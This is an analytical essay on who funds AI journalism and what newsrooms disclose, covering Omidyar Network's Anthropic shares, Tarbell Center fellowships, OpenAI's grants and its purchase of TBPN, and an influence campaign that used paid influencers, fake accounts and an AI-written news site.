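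ZeroHedge reported that in the first half of 2026 Sun had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network's programme for reporters in residence. Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, also owns shares in Anthropic. It bought them from FTX's bankruptcy estate in March 2024 for $1.5 million, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The Times mentioned none of this alongside the essay.

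Published figures for the stake can look inconsistent. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* reports that Omidyar Network bought about 50,000 shares, which would have been worth only about $4 million at the offer price of $83. Anthropic presumably split its stock after the purchase, turning each share into several.

The Ford Foundation also acquired $5 million worth of Anthropic shares that month, and neither it nor Omidyar Network is an effective altruist funder. But Omidyar Network has described itself as more than a passive shareholder, saying that it brought together a group of charities to invest in Anthropic and helps the company meet its commitments to society. It therefore has a stake in Anthropic's reputation for responsibility as well as in its share price, and that reputation was close to the subject of Sun's essay.

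Sun disclosed the residency on her own website, where she thanks Omidyar Network's programme, her paying subscribers and two other backers. One of those two, Emergent Ventures, also gave a grant to The Argument. Sun says she works "without any external editorial oversight" and belongs to no camp, and she names effective altruism as an example. The disclosure of her funding was useful to her newsletter's subscribers, but it did not include the Anthropic shares, and few Times readers would have thought to look for it on her website.

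### A grant, a residency and a shareholder

Sun had also received a grant from the Tarbell Center. Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, replied that it had not paid for her essay in the Times. It had paid for her August article about data centres, which disclosed the grant. Omidyar Network said its residents have complete editorial control. ZeroHedge's story included no response from the Times.

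The payments in the two disputes were for different purposes.

| Recipient | Funder | What the money was for | Funder's tie to Anthropic | Where readers could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving | The newsletter | Its main donors invested early and later gave up their shares | Transformer's ethics page |
| Sun | Tarbell Center | One article on data centres, August 2026 | Coefficient is its largest donor | The article itself |
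| Sun | Omidyar Network | A residency in the first half of 2026 | Owns shares | Sun's website |

Crosson's answer deals with the Tarbell grant. A reporting grant pays for a particular story, and that story is the natural place to disclose it. To connect the grant with the essay, a critic has to go from Sun to the centre, then to Coefficient, and then to a couple who no longer own the shares. The Times could reasonably have decided that this connection was too remote to mention.

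ZeroHedge's account understated Coefficient's grants to the centre, the largest link in that chain. It used a Fox News figure of just over $4.7 million, about a fifth of the amount in Manifund's database. But the larger figure does not strengthen the connection between the August grant and an essay about Anthropic.

The residency is harder to dismiss. It supported Sun's work in general for several months, and she said she had been talking to Anthropic's employees for a year. That year must have overlapped with the residency, so a shareholder in Anthropic was helping to support her while she gathered at least some of the material. Editorial control protects a writer from instructions, but readers can still be unaware of the support.

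There are reasons to think Omidyar Network's support had little effect on Sun. Her residency had ended months before the essay appeared, and she had a new employer, so Omidyar Network had no payment left to withhold. No evidence has emerged that anyone there suggested the essay's subject, saw it in advance or tried to change it. Omidyar Network also funds much work by critics of technology companies. A writer might go easy on a past supporter out of gratitude, but Sun's gratitude would have had to extend to a company that her supporter partly owned.

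The Guardian had already dealt with a similar problem in its series on AI, work and power, which Omidyar Network supported. The series at first didn't mention the Anthropic shares, but the newspaper later added a note about them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation. The Guardian had more reason than the Times to disclose the stake in one respect, because the newspaper itself had the support, not a writer it hired afterwards. But the Times had a stronger reason in another respect, because Sun's essay was about Anthropic rather than AI in general, and some of its readers were deciding that week whether to buy the shares. The Times could have adequately disclosed the stake in one sentence under the essay.

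### From ZeroHedge to "Anthropic funding"

The story changed as it spread. On 30 November the conservative site HotAir ran it with a headline accusing the Times of ignoring "that Anthropic funding behind our new AI opinion writer". Strom (2026), in *NYTimes*, was wrong about the source, because Sun's funding came from a minor investor in Anthropic, not from Anthropic itself. The investor's $55 million was a tiny fraction of the company's value, which was well over a trillion dollars. By Strom's standard, Google would be funding anyone with a grant from a foundation that owned Google shares.

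The story's partisan origin is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it. Sun's website confirms the residency, and Omidyar Network announced its purchase of the shares in 2024. ZeroHedge was right that the Times had left out something its readers would have wanted to know. The mistake was to treat the money as part of a single network. Tani had reported a year earlier that allies of accelerationists were using the media to argue that AI sceptics and effective altruists "aligned with Anthropic" had influenced the Biden administration and Democratic staff in Congress. Anyone who starts with that idea can easily add Omidyar Network to the same group, even though it comes from a different tradition and Sun says she is not an effective altruist.

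If the complaint is about commercial interests, Omidyar Network's shares are more relevant than anything Coefficient did, and effective altruism has nothing to do with it. Transformer is the better example of a movement's influence on journalism, because an effective altruist funder supports the whole publication and its editor once worked for the movement. Anthropic's share price is mostly irrelevant to that complaint, though.

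Both articles were opinion, and readers expect an opinion writer to take a side, so Hashim was not at fault for taking one. But readers also usually assume that the opinion is the writer's own, and a payment from an interested party gives them a reason to ask whether it is. Opinion can also affect a publication's news. The Times has separate editors for its newsroom and its Opinion section, so the reporters who cover Anthropic do not work for the people who hired Sun. Transformer is too small for such a division. After 9 November, the editor responsible for its reporting on Nvidia had publicly called for the company's chief executive to go, and saw him return two weeks later.

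At the Times, Sun's work on unsigned editorials may pose a harder problem than her newsletter. The newsletter carries her name, so a note about the residency could go at the bottom whenever she writes about Anthropic. If she helps write an editorial about the company, readers will not know she was involved, so a disclosure on her website will not help them. Her editors would have to decide whether she should work on it.

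## How AI companies and their allies pay for coverage

OpenAI complained about who paid NBC's reporter, but it spends heavily on newsrooms itself. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, far ahead of Google and Microsoft. He adds that Anthropic has not contributed. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, almost as much as the $26 million that Manifund records for the Tarbell Center from all its donors since 2022. OpenAI's money pays mostly for software and engineers, while the center's pays for reporting on AI.

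### Grants, credits and licences

One of OpenAI's main partners is the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that supports local news. In 2023 OpenAI gave it $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, which newsrooms can spend only on OpenAI's products. In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The first gift paid for grants to 31 local news organisations and a studio that helps newsrooms build AI tools for jobs such as translation and fundraising. OpenAI gets some goodwill and many newsrooms that know how to use its software. Credits make up $8 million of the $18 million total and presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

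OpenAI also pays for engineers at local newspapers through the Lenfest Institute, another journalism nonprofit. The newspapers hire them as fellows to build products, and they don't write the news. The programme began in 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism*. In September 2026 OpenAI alone added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*.

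That month OpenAI (2026) also announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and staff at two journalism schools, CUNY's Newmark school in New York and Northwestern's Medill. Jeremy Gilbert, a professor at Medill, said cost should not keep students from the latest tools. OpenAI benefits because several hundred future journalists get used to its product. Some of them may later cover the company, though reporters who use Google every day have still written critically about it.

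In a licensing deal, a news organization sells the use of its work rather than receiving a gift. In July 2023 the Associated Press let OpenAI train its models on part of an archive going back to 1985, in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. OpenAI says it also wants partnerships that let ChatGPT show current news with attribution. The American Journalism Project's deal did not include a licence to train on its newsrooms' work.

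Axios has a deal with OpenAI that combines the two. OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive and is helping to pay for its expansion into Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios disclosed this at the end of its July story and said it has editorial independence, which is more than NBC told its readers at first. The story quoted an OpenAI executive and the head of the American Journalism Project, and it mentioned the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, but it quoted nobody with doubts about the money. A short business story may not need a critic. Still, Axios left readers to judge whether the conflict it disclosed had affected the story.

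Publishers that refuse to license their work can have a conflict of interest too. New York Times reporters cover OpenAI while their employer is suing it for damages. The Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports that the Times had spent more than $28 million on the lawsuit.

Tofel doesn't think newsrooms should vet donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that if a newsroom keeps a list of banned donors, readers may doubt that it can cover those donors fairly, and may think it endorses everyone else. At ProPublica he would have taken money from the Koch family, the conservative industrialists. By the same reasoning, a newsroom could take Coefficient Giving's money. He still urged caution about OpenAI, and disclosed that he occasionally consults for the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

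Technology companies have withdrawn funding for journalism before. In *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023), Mathew Ingram recalled that Google and Facebook had each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and that Facebook's owner had since ended most of its funding. Ingram had long argued that the two companies spent the money partly to forestall regulation. He suspected that OpenAI, which federal regulators were then investigating, might have a similar motive. Sarabeth Berman, who runs the American Journalism Project, disagreed about OpenAI's motives but accepted that AI companies might one day stop paying.

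### Buying the programme

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show popular with founders and investors. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions*. Even $100 million would be almost four times what the Tarbell Center has raised in five years.

OpenAI (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, it said they would help with the company's communications and report to Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs. Sam Altman said he did not expect them to go any easier on OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that the promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the staff and can replace them. It also reports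 that the show will close its advertising business, which had been expected to help bring in more than $30 million this year. The hosts will then depend on the company they cover in a way that a Tarbell fellow at Bloomberg does not.

The show's hosts were not especially critical of OpenAI before the company bought it. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes friendly interviews and a giant gong that the hosts bang to celebrate funding rounds. The purchase was at least public, and the historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that viewers may take the show less seriously if they see it as a publicity vehicle.

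### Paid influencers and false accounts

Other industry money has been much harder for audiences to see. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 and has mostly opposed strict state laws on AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have together given $25 million. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

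In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, had invited her to join a social media campaign. SM4 was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, reproduces long extracts from her article. In the suggested script, the speaker worries that China could get "personal data from me and my kids". Lorenz also found two influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, who had praised American AI in posts that were marked as advertisements but did not name the advertiser.

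The evidence for this campaign is strong because the agency approached Lorenz directly, other influencers described similar offers, and she obtained the briefing document. OpenAI told her it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support.

Lorenz later worked with Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, to connect Build American AI to anonymous accounts on X. One account, according to the newsletter Obsolete, was called "Doomers are dumb". Another, "John Doomer", posed as someone worried about AI risk and posted a picture of an assault rifle with a threatening caption. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman's property. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the accounts Lorenz and Johnston had exposed.

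### Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had accused OpenAI of intimidation, received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee, and the email already included the headline. Calvin sent it to Johnston, who could find no trace of a reporter by that name.

For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through a program that detects AI writing. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code was better evidence, since detectors can be wrong. The code referred to an "AI interviewer" and included a button for generating a story draft. The editorial review of a typical article took 44 seconds. A Harvard professor had answered the site's questions believing that independent journalists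 ran it.

Johnston traced a possible connection between Acutus and Leading the Future through Novus, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus quoted Hynes in one article and ran others that suited Novus's clients. Those clients included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Landymore called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, and Johnston qualified his own account with "if I'm right".

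Leading the Future confirmed part of the story. It said it had not known about Acutus, but that one of its vendors appeared to have used the site, and that it had dropped the vendor. Nobody has shown that the super PAC ordered the articles or paid to set up the site. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. This mix looks more like the work of a public relations firm serving several clients than that of a site built for the AI industry.

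The connection to OpenAI is weaker still, although Johnston's headline calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that it does not direct Leading the Future. But Lehane advised on setting up the group, and Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four funders of his project. Leamer later said the "corporate funders all have a say".

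Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given money to it or its affiliates. Leamer's message is the best evidence against the denial, because he should know who funds his group, though he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. Their money could still have reached the group through the super PAC, which Leamer said funds it.

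Some of those reporting on this network have interests of their own. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, and Johnston says an anonymous account linked to the network had attacked him personally. A reader of his article pointed out that he should disclose his own funding sources. But Leading the Future's admission about the vendor doesn't depend on the trustworthiness of Transformer or Johnston.

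Acutus had almost no readers, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that the site had published nothing new since Johnston exposed it. The influencers probably reached far more people.

### How the two kinds of money compare

| Payment | Amount | Who controls the content | Where the audience can learn who paid | Whether the payer is part of the story |
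|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | About $26m raised since 2022 | Host newsrooms, or its own editor at Transformer | Funding pages and some articles | Sometimes |
| OpenAI's newsroom grants | $25m in cash, plus credits | The newsrooms | Announcements and some articles | Sometimes, as at Axios |
| TBPN | Low hundreds of millions | Its hosts, who work for OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement | Often |
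| Build American AI's influencers | $5,000 offered per video, total unknown | Influencers, with a suggested script | Not in the posts Lorenz found | Its backers' industry is |
| Acutus | Unknown | Its anonymous operators | Nowhere on the site | Some articles attacked the AI industry's critics |

The industry's political spending is much larger than any of its grants to newsrooms. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms, some of it from Anthropic's side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and its rival network, Public First, spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. That is over four-fifths of what the Tarbell Center has ever raised.

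Some funders therefore spend more than effective altruists to influence what people hear about AI, and some are less open about it. But effective altruist funders are unusual in paying so directly for AI reporters at other people's newsrooms. OpenAI's grants mostly buy tools, and a tool such as an archive search engine has little effect on how a local paper covers AI. The Tarbell Center also chooses which candidates its host newsrooms can consider, while newspapers in the Lenfest programme do their own hiring. The blogger Stephen Downes considers Tarbell's selection of candidates a form of influence, and sees the fellowships as another example of how much respected journalism third parties pay for.

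### Is the complaint about Tarbell selective?

The center's critics have said much less about the industry's money, and its defenders can fairly ask why. Four months after OpenAI's objection to NBC's fellow became public, the company bought a show that regularly covers it. The Washington Examiner investigated fellows who work under outside editors and whose main donors are public, while readers of Acutus could not find out that their reporter did not exist. A critic who objects to the center but not to the industry's spending probably minds the center's views on AI more than its funding.

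Critics still have reasons to single out the center. Viewers can guess what OpenAI wants from a programme it owns, but few NBC viewers will have heard of Coefficient Giving or know its views on AI. A critic could also reasonably worry more about money for reporting than about money for software.

Even if the complaint is selective, neither Acutus nor NBC's missing disclosure excuses the other. In its June statement, OpenAI wrote that groups advocating on AI should "be honest about whom they represent". Viewers of the TikTok videos should have been told about Build American AI for the same reason.

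## What writers and newsrooms should disclose

Most of the newsrooms in these disputes disclosed something about who had paid for the work. The arguments were about what they left out or added late.

| Outlet | Who paid | What readers could learn | When and where | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Bankman-Fried's family foundation | The donor and the purpose of the grant | When ProPublica announced it | Conservative media, after FTX failed |
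| Future Perfect | The same foundation | The $200,000 grant | In articles about Bankman-Fried, from August 2022 | Defector and others, after FTX failed |
| Future Perfect | James McClave's foundation | Its support and his investment in Anthropic | In coverage of Anthropic | No prominent critic |
| Semafor | Bankman-Fried, as an investor | His investment | In stories about him or FTX | Elon Musk |
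| NBC News | Tarbell Center | The Future of Life Institute's support for the center | After publication | OpenAI |
| The Guardian | Omidyar Network | Its Anthropic shares, but not their value | In a note added later | Media Research Center |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving | Its role as main funder | On the ethics page, not in the editorial on Huang | ZeroHedge |
| The New York Times | Omidyar Network, before the Times hired Sun | Her residency | On Sun's website, not in the Times | ZeroHedge |

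Newsrooms were fairly open about money they received directly. ProPublica announced its $5 million with an enthusiastic quote from Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe. According to The Post Millennial's *FTX crypto bro showered media orgs*, when Musk asked Semafor "what's going on here?", its founder, Ben Smith, replied that Semafor had taken Bankman-Fried's investment and disclosed it whenever it covered him.

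NBC at first did not disclose a donor to the organisation that paid its reporter. The Guardian named its supporter but did not disclose the supporter's shares, and the Times did not mention a payment that had ended before it hired the writer. Beliefs hardly appear in the table because few newsrooms treat them as something to disclose.

### What existing rules would have asked of NBC

The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* (2014) tells reporters to avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived", and to disclose the ones they can't avoid. Under this code, NBC should first have considered giving the story to a reporter whose pay didn't come partly from the Future of Life Institute. If nobody else could do it, NBC should have disclosed the funding in a note. The code does not mention a donor's donors, and the society calls it a guide, not a set of rules, so nobody could have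 penalised NBC for ignoring it.

Newsrooms often fail to enforce their own ethics codes. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review blames undisclosed conflicts of interest more on this failure than on unethical reporters. Its writer had pushed Wired, Vox and the British Medical Journal into making late disclosures, much as OpenAI pushed NBC.

The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), a network of 500 newsrooms, is more specific. In its *Membership Standards*, INN asks members to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and to keep anonymous gifts to about 15% of revenue. NBC is a commercial company, so it doesn't have to follow these standards. Even if it did, the rule on donors would not have applied, because the donor gave its money to the Tarbell Center, not to NBC. But INN also looks for a disclaimer at the bottom of any story about an organisation in which an editorial staffer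 has a business interest. A salary that comes partly from that organisation would probably count as such an interest.

INN is sceptical of firewalls, the protection the center emphasises most. It argues that the public cannot know whether a firewall blocks influence, and that naming donors lets people judge for themselves.

The rule that best fits NBC's story comes from a memo The New York Times (2010) sent to its freelancers. Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, warned them about "undisclosed ties between the writer and people or institutions mentioned in an article". NBC's article mentioned the institute, and the reporter had a tie to it through the center. Corbett wanted freelancers to meet the same standards as staff because readers don't distinguish between them, and readers don't distinguish fellows from staff either.

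The memo is less clear about Sun, because her former supporter owned shares in Anthropic, the subject of her essay, and a shareholder is not the same as an institution mentioned in the article. But the Times also had freelancers fill in and update a questionnaire about possible conflicts. Sun had freelanced for the paper before it hired her, so her editors could have learned of the residency from the questionnaire if the paper still used it. Omidyar Network had also publicly listed her as a 2026 resident.

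NBC might not have needed a note under Vox's *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026), because Vox's promise covers its own current grants, and the institute made its grant in 2024, to somebody else. Vox is firmer about much smaller sums, and always includes a notice when an article contains links that earn Vox a commission on readers' purchases.

The Tarbell Center's firewall would not have required a note either, because NBC's editors could have fully controlled the story and still published it without one.

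The center's newsletter, Transformer, has a better rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) commits the editors to disclosing the relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. If NBC had applied this rule to the center's funders, it would have included the note from the start. The rule did not require a note in Shakeel Hashim's editorial on Jensen Huang.

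### Belonging without being paid

A writer's beliefs can affect their work for much longer than a grant does, and may be the reason they got the grant. The call for applicants to the *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described ideal candidates as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Placements for that fellowship began in the month that NBC's fellow arrived. The following year's call instead asked for people who were "thinking deeply" about the technology's implications. The earlier wording doesn't establish what NBC's fellow believed, but readers might find it more useful to know that the programme had looked for worried applicants than to know about one of its smaller donors.

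A public list of reporters' beliefs would be very useful to anyone who wanted to discredit them. In 2026 the Times published an investigation into messages from Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Some of his supporters pointed out in response that one of the reporters had helped to run a pro-Israel student group decades earlier, according to Semafor's *New York Times’ Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* (2026). The investigation had nothing to do with Israel. Newspapers don't print the religion of the reporter who covers the Vatican, so a special rule for effective altruists would be hard to defend.

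A disclosure rule is better based on actions than on convictions, because an editor can check whether a writer has worked for one of the movement's organisations or donates to organisations they cover. The journalists' society asks reporters to examine how their values may shape their work, but doesn't ask them to publish the results. Signing a giving pledge is a borderline case that seems relevant to an article about effective altruism but not to one about chip exports.

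A publication with a shared outlook on AI should disclose it, because the outlook affects what everyone there writes. INN expects newsrooms with a point of view on an issue to be open about it. Transformer does this well. It says on its ethics page that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon reshape society and that the technology could pose serious risks, and that it covers AI "through that lens". Future Perfect has been open about its outlook since it began. NBC has no such outlook, so a fellow there who holds strong views about AI should at least tell the editor who assigns the stories.

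### What to tell an editor and what to tell readers

That distinction also helps with personal ties. Kendall Powell, a freelance science writer, tells her assigning editors about anything with "the slightest whiff of a conflict". The editor can then decide whether to reassign the story, add a note or do nothing. In *Conflicts of Interest Guidance for Science Writers*, Powell estimates that she lost at most a handful of assignments in 17 years because of these disclosures.

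Transformer bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. It does not disclose friendships. Coefficient Giving, which provides most of Transformer's funding, requires its own grant-making staff to declare close friends, previous employers and mentors where these overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. These declarations go to Coefficient's lawyers, not the public. A newsroom could also collect such declarations privately, without publishing a list of its staff's friends.

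Casey Newton, who writes the Platformer newsletter, tells readers much more. His fiancé is a software engineer at Anthropic. Platformer's *Ethics policy* says that the couple share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate, and that the fiancé won't be a source. Newton emails a link to this disclosure to every new subscriber. He now has another tie to explain, because the Tarbell Center is helping to pay for "Machine Gods", his programme with Kevin Roose. Its viewers need to be told about both ties, since they may never have subscribed to the newsletter.

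### How far up the chain of funders

A strict rule that required disclosing only the direct funder would be easy to follow. Every foundation has donors, most donors have investments, and tracing these links far enough would connect almost everyone in AI. A note that traced Sun's Tarbell grant back to Anthropic could mislead readers into thinking the company had paid her.

But the payer's name is often uninformative. Few readers know what the Tarbell Center is, and its name suggests a journalism school more than a project of donors who fear AI. Readers also learn little from the name Build American AI. If notices always named only the payer, a donor could stay hidden by setting up an organisation with a bland name.

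A reasonable compromise would be to also disclose a payer's donor if the donor appears in the story, however little it gave, or if it provides most of the payer's money and has a known interest in the subject. The first condition covers the Future of Life Institute in NBC's article. As the Washington Examiner described it, NBC's note met this standard only in part, because it mentioned the institute but not Coefficient, by far the center's largest donor.

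The Daily Caller News Foundation complained that The Guardian's note about Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares left out the size of the investment. A figure would have helped, since a stake worth millions of dollars matters more than one worth a few thousand. But the stake's value rose enormously after Omidyar Network bought it, so any figure would have needed an explanation. The newspaper could give the purchase price and year, which would stay accurate.

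### When a past payment stops mattering

Before it hired Sun, the Times had already failed to disclose donations to a columnist's past campaign. The columnist, Nicholas Kristof, ran for governor of Oregon in 2021 and then returned to the paper, which promised that he would either avoid writing about his campaign's donors or disclose the donations. Semafor found at least a dozen lapses. Kristof had praised the work of Bill Gates, who with Melinda French Gates had given the campaign $100,000, and had quoted Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who gave $1,000. The Times agreed that it should have made the donations clearer and began reviewing the columns.

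Patrick Lee Plaisance, an ethics professor at Penn State, thought no disclosure was necessary. He saw no sign that anyone had bought coverage, and he struggled to see a conflict of interest when Kristof quoted a donor five years after the campaign. He is surely right about Nye, whose opinion on foreign policy was worth quoting however much he had donated. He is less convincing about Gates, because $100,000 is a lot of money to a campaign and Kristof repeatedly praised Gates's projects. In any case, the Times would have done better to make a narrower promise and keep it.

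Sun's payment was more recent and more personal. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, a notice on an effective altruist opportunities page, lists the terms as $8,000 a month for six months, plus $2,000 for travel. Residents publish a story every month and can draw on Omidyar Network's staff, grantees and partners. After six months, even a reporter with full editorial independence would know the funder's people and how they see the subject, and would still have that knowledge after the stipend ended.

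Some independent writers avoid the question of time limits by disclosing everything. Timothy Lee's *Disclosure Statement* (2026) lists every source of income he has had since the start of 2008, including a share of the ticket sales from a conference on self-driving cars. He says his newsletter, Understanding AI, has no outside donors or investors. Like the disclosure on Sun's website, Lee's statement helps a newsletter's regular readers more than people who come across an article in a newspaper.

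For articles, the most useful test is whether the money supported the reporting. If a grant covered some of the months when a writer was doing interviews, the writer should disclose it even if the article comes out years later. By that test, the Times should have mentioned Sun's residency. A payment from an interested party that didn't support the article matters less as time passes. For a reporting grant of that kind, two years of disclosure seems long enough, though any cut-off is arbitrary. Hashim's years at the Centre for Effective Altruism will be relevant to his articles about the movement for much longer, because former colleagues remain friends and sources.

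### Experts who share the reporter's donor

Coefficient Giving helps fund both Tarbell fellows and Redwood Research. If a fellow writes about a dangerous new model and quotes a Redwood researcher, the two will look to readers like independent people who are both worried. The journalists' code says the public is entitled to "as much information as possible" about the motives of sources, and that obviously includes who funds an expert's salary. Reporters would normally disclose this if an article about oil quoted an expert from an institute that an oil company funded.

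Disclosing every expert's funding would make articles very hard to read. A piece with five experts would need five clauses about money, and the reporter would have to research each one. It might also be unfair. A small nonprofit with one large donor is easy to label, while a professor whose department gets money from Google, the government and a dozen foundations would probably go unlabelled. AI safety researchers would then look bought and other experts neutral, although both depend on grants.

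Disclosure rules should be less strict for experts than for writers, because a writer decides what the whole article is about and whom to call, while a source usually contributes a sentence or two. An article should still briefly mention an expert's funding when the donor has a stake in the specific question, or when the article treats several experts as independent confirmation of the same point. VentureBeat's article on stolen AI models needed this disclosure for the second reason, since its experts from RAND and Anthropic belonged to the same community. Interviewing a security specialist outside that community would have helped readers more than the disclosure.

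### What disclosure does to writers and readers

The best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, but other advisers earned more when the guesses were high. The researchers told only some guessers about this conflict of interest.

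| Adviser's position | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less. Their guesses averaged $6.02 below it, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know. But disclosure also led the advisers to inflate their advice by another $4, more than the extra $2.67 the guessers took off. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. Cain and his colleagues thought some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

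Unlike these advisers, NBC's fellow had an editor and fact-checkers, wrote about documents that OpenAI could compare with its own files, and earned nothing extra if readers believed the story. These conditions make it much harder for a reporter to exaggerate after disclosing a tie. The experiment gives more reason to worry about a newsletter writer with no editor, who could come to feel that a thorough ethics page excuses a one-sided article.

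Disclosure has better effects when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it. This may be the most valuable effect for newsrooms, since an editor who knows a story will carry a disclosure note has a reason to think about who should write it.

The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure changes readers' judgments. For *Does declaration of competing interests affect readers' perceptions?* (2002), Chaudhry and colleagues sent readers of the British Medical Journal two versions of the same short report. In one, the authors declared that they worked for a company with an interest in the subject, and readers found that version less important and less believable. But in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019),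 John and colleagues showed authors' declarations to only some of a medical journal's reviewers, and both groups gave the papers about the same ratings.

Neither study shows that a notice helps people tell biased work from sound work. In the first, readers gave a lower rating to a report that was no worse than the other, and in the second, trained reviewers made no visible use of the information. Both studies involved medical research, and news readers may behave differently. Still, a newsroom that publishes a notice should expect to lose some trust, including trust that the article deserves.

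### A sample notice

Suppose a Tarbell fellow at an invented newspaper, the *Lakeside Courier*, writes 800 words about Anthropic's plans for a local data center. The note at the end might read:

> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter's salary. Most of the center's money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic and moved their shares to a nonprofit in 2025. The *Courier*'s editors assigned and edited this article.

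The note is 48 words, or 6% of the article's length, which is short enough for print or a website. It would take about 20 seconds to read on the radio, so a broadcaster would probably name only the center and its main donor on air and put the rest online. An article about chatbots in schools that didn't mention Anthropic could leave out the part about the shares.

The bigger drawback is that the note may make readers suspicious. Many will recognise only Anthropic in it, and some will conclude that Anthropic's friends paid for the article. They may call a favourable article an advertisement and not know what to think of a critical one. The note's last sentence is meant to reassure them, but they can't check it, as INN points out about firewalls in general.

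The *Courier* would lose more if it omitted the note and Anthropic or a rival newspaper revealed the information a month later. An editor who finds the note too embarrassing to print can assign the story to another reporter.

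## Does the affiliation bias coverage?

Critics who say that effective altruism biases AI news may be making any of four claims, which they often conflate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one does little to prove the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders dictate stories | A donor's instruction to an editor, or a grant cut after unwelcome coverage | Stories that hurt a donor, published while the donor was paying |
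| Funding changes which stories get written | More AI stories, or different ones, at newsrooms that took the money than at similar newsrooms that didn't | The same mix of stories at both |
| Affiliated writers use a narrow set of sources | Fellows quoting the donors' circle more than other reporters do on the same subjects | No gap, or a wider range of sources |
| The coverage distracts people from present harms | Readers, editors or legislators caring less about fraud or discrimination after hearing about extinction | Concern about present harms that holds steady or rises |

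### Do funders dictate stories?

Nobody has published a case in which an effective altruist donor ordered, changed or killed an article about AI, though OpenAI, the Washington Examiner and ZeroHedge all had reasons to look for one. Such interference could have gone unreported, because a phone call leaves few traces and a journalist who got one might not want to talk about it.

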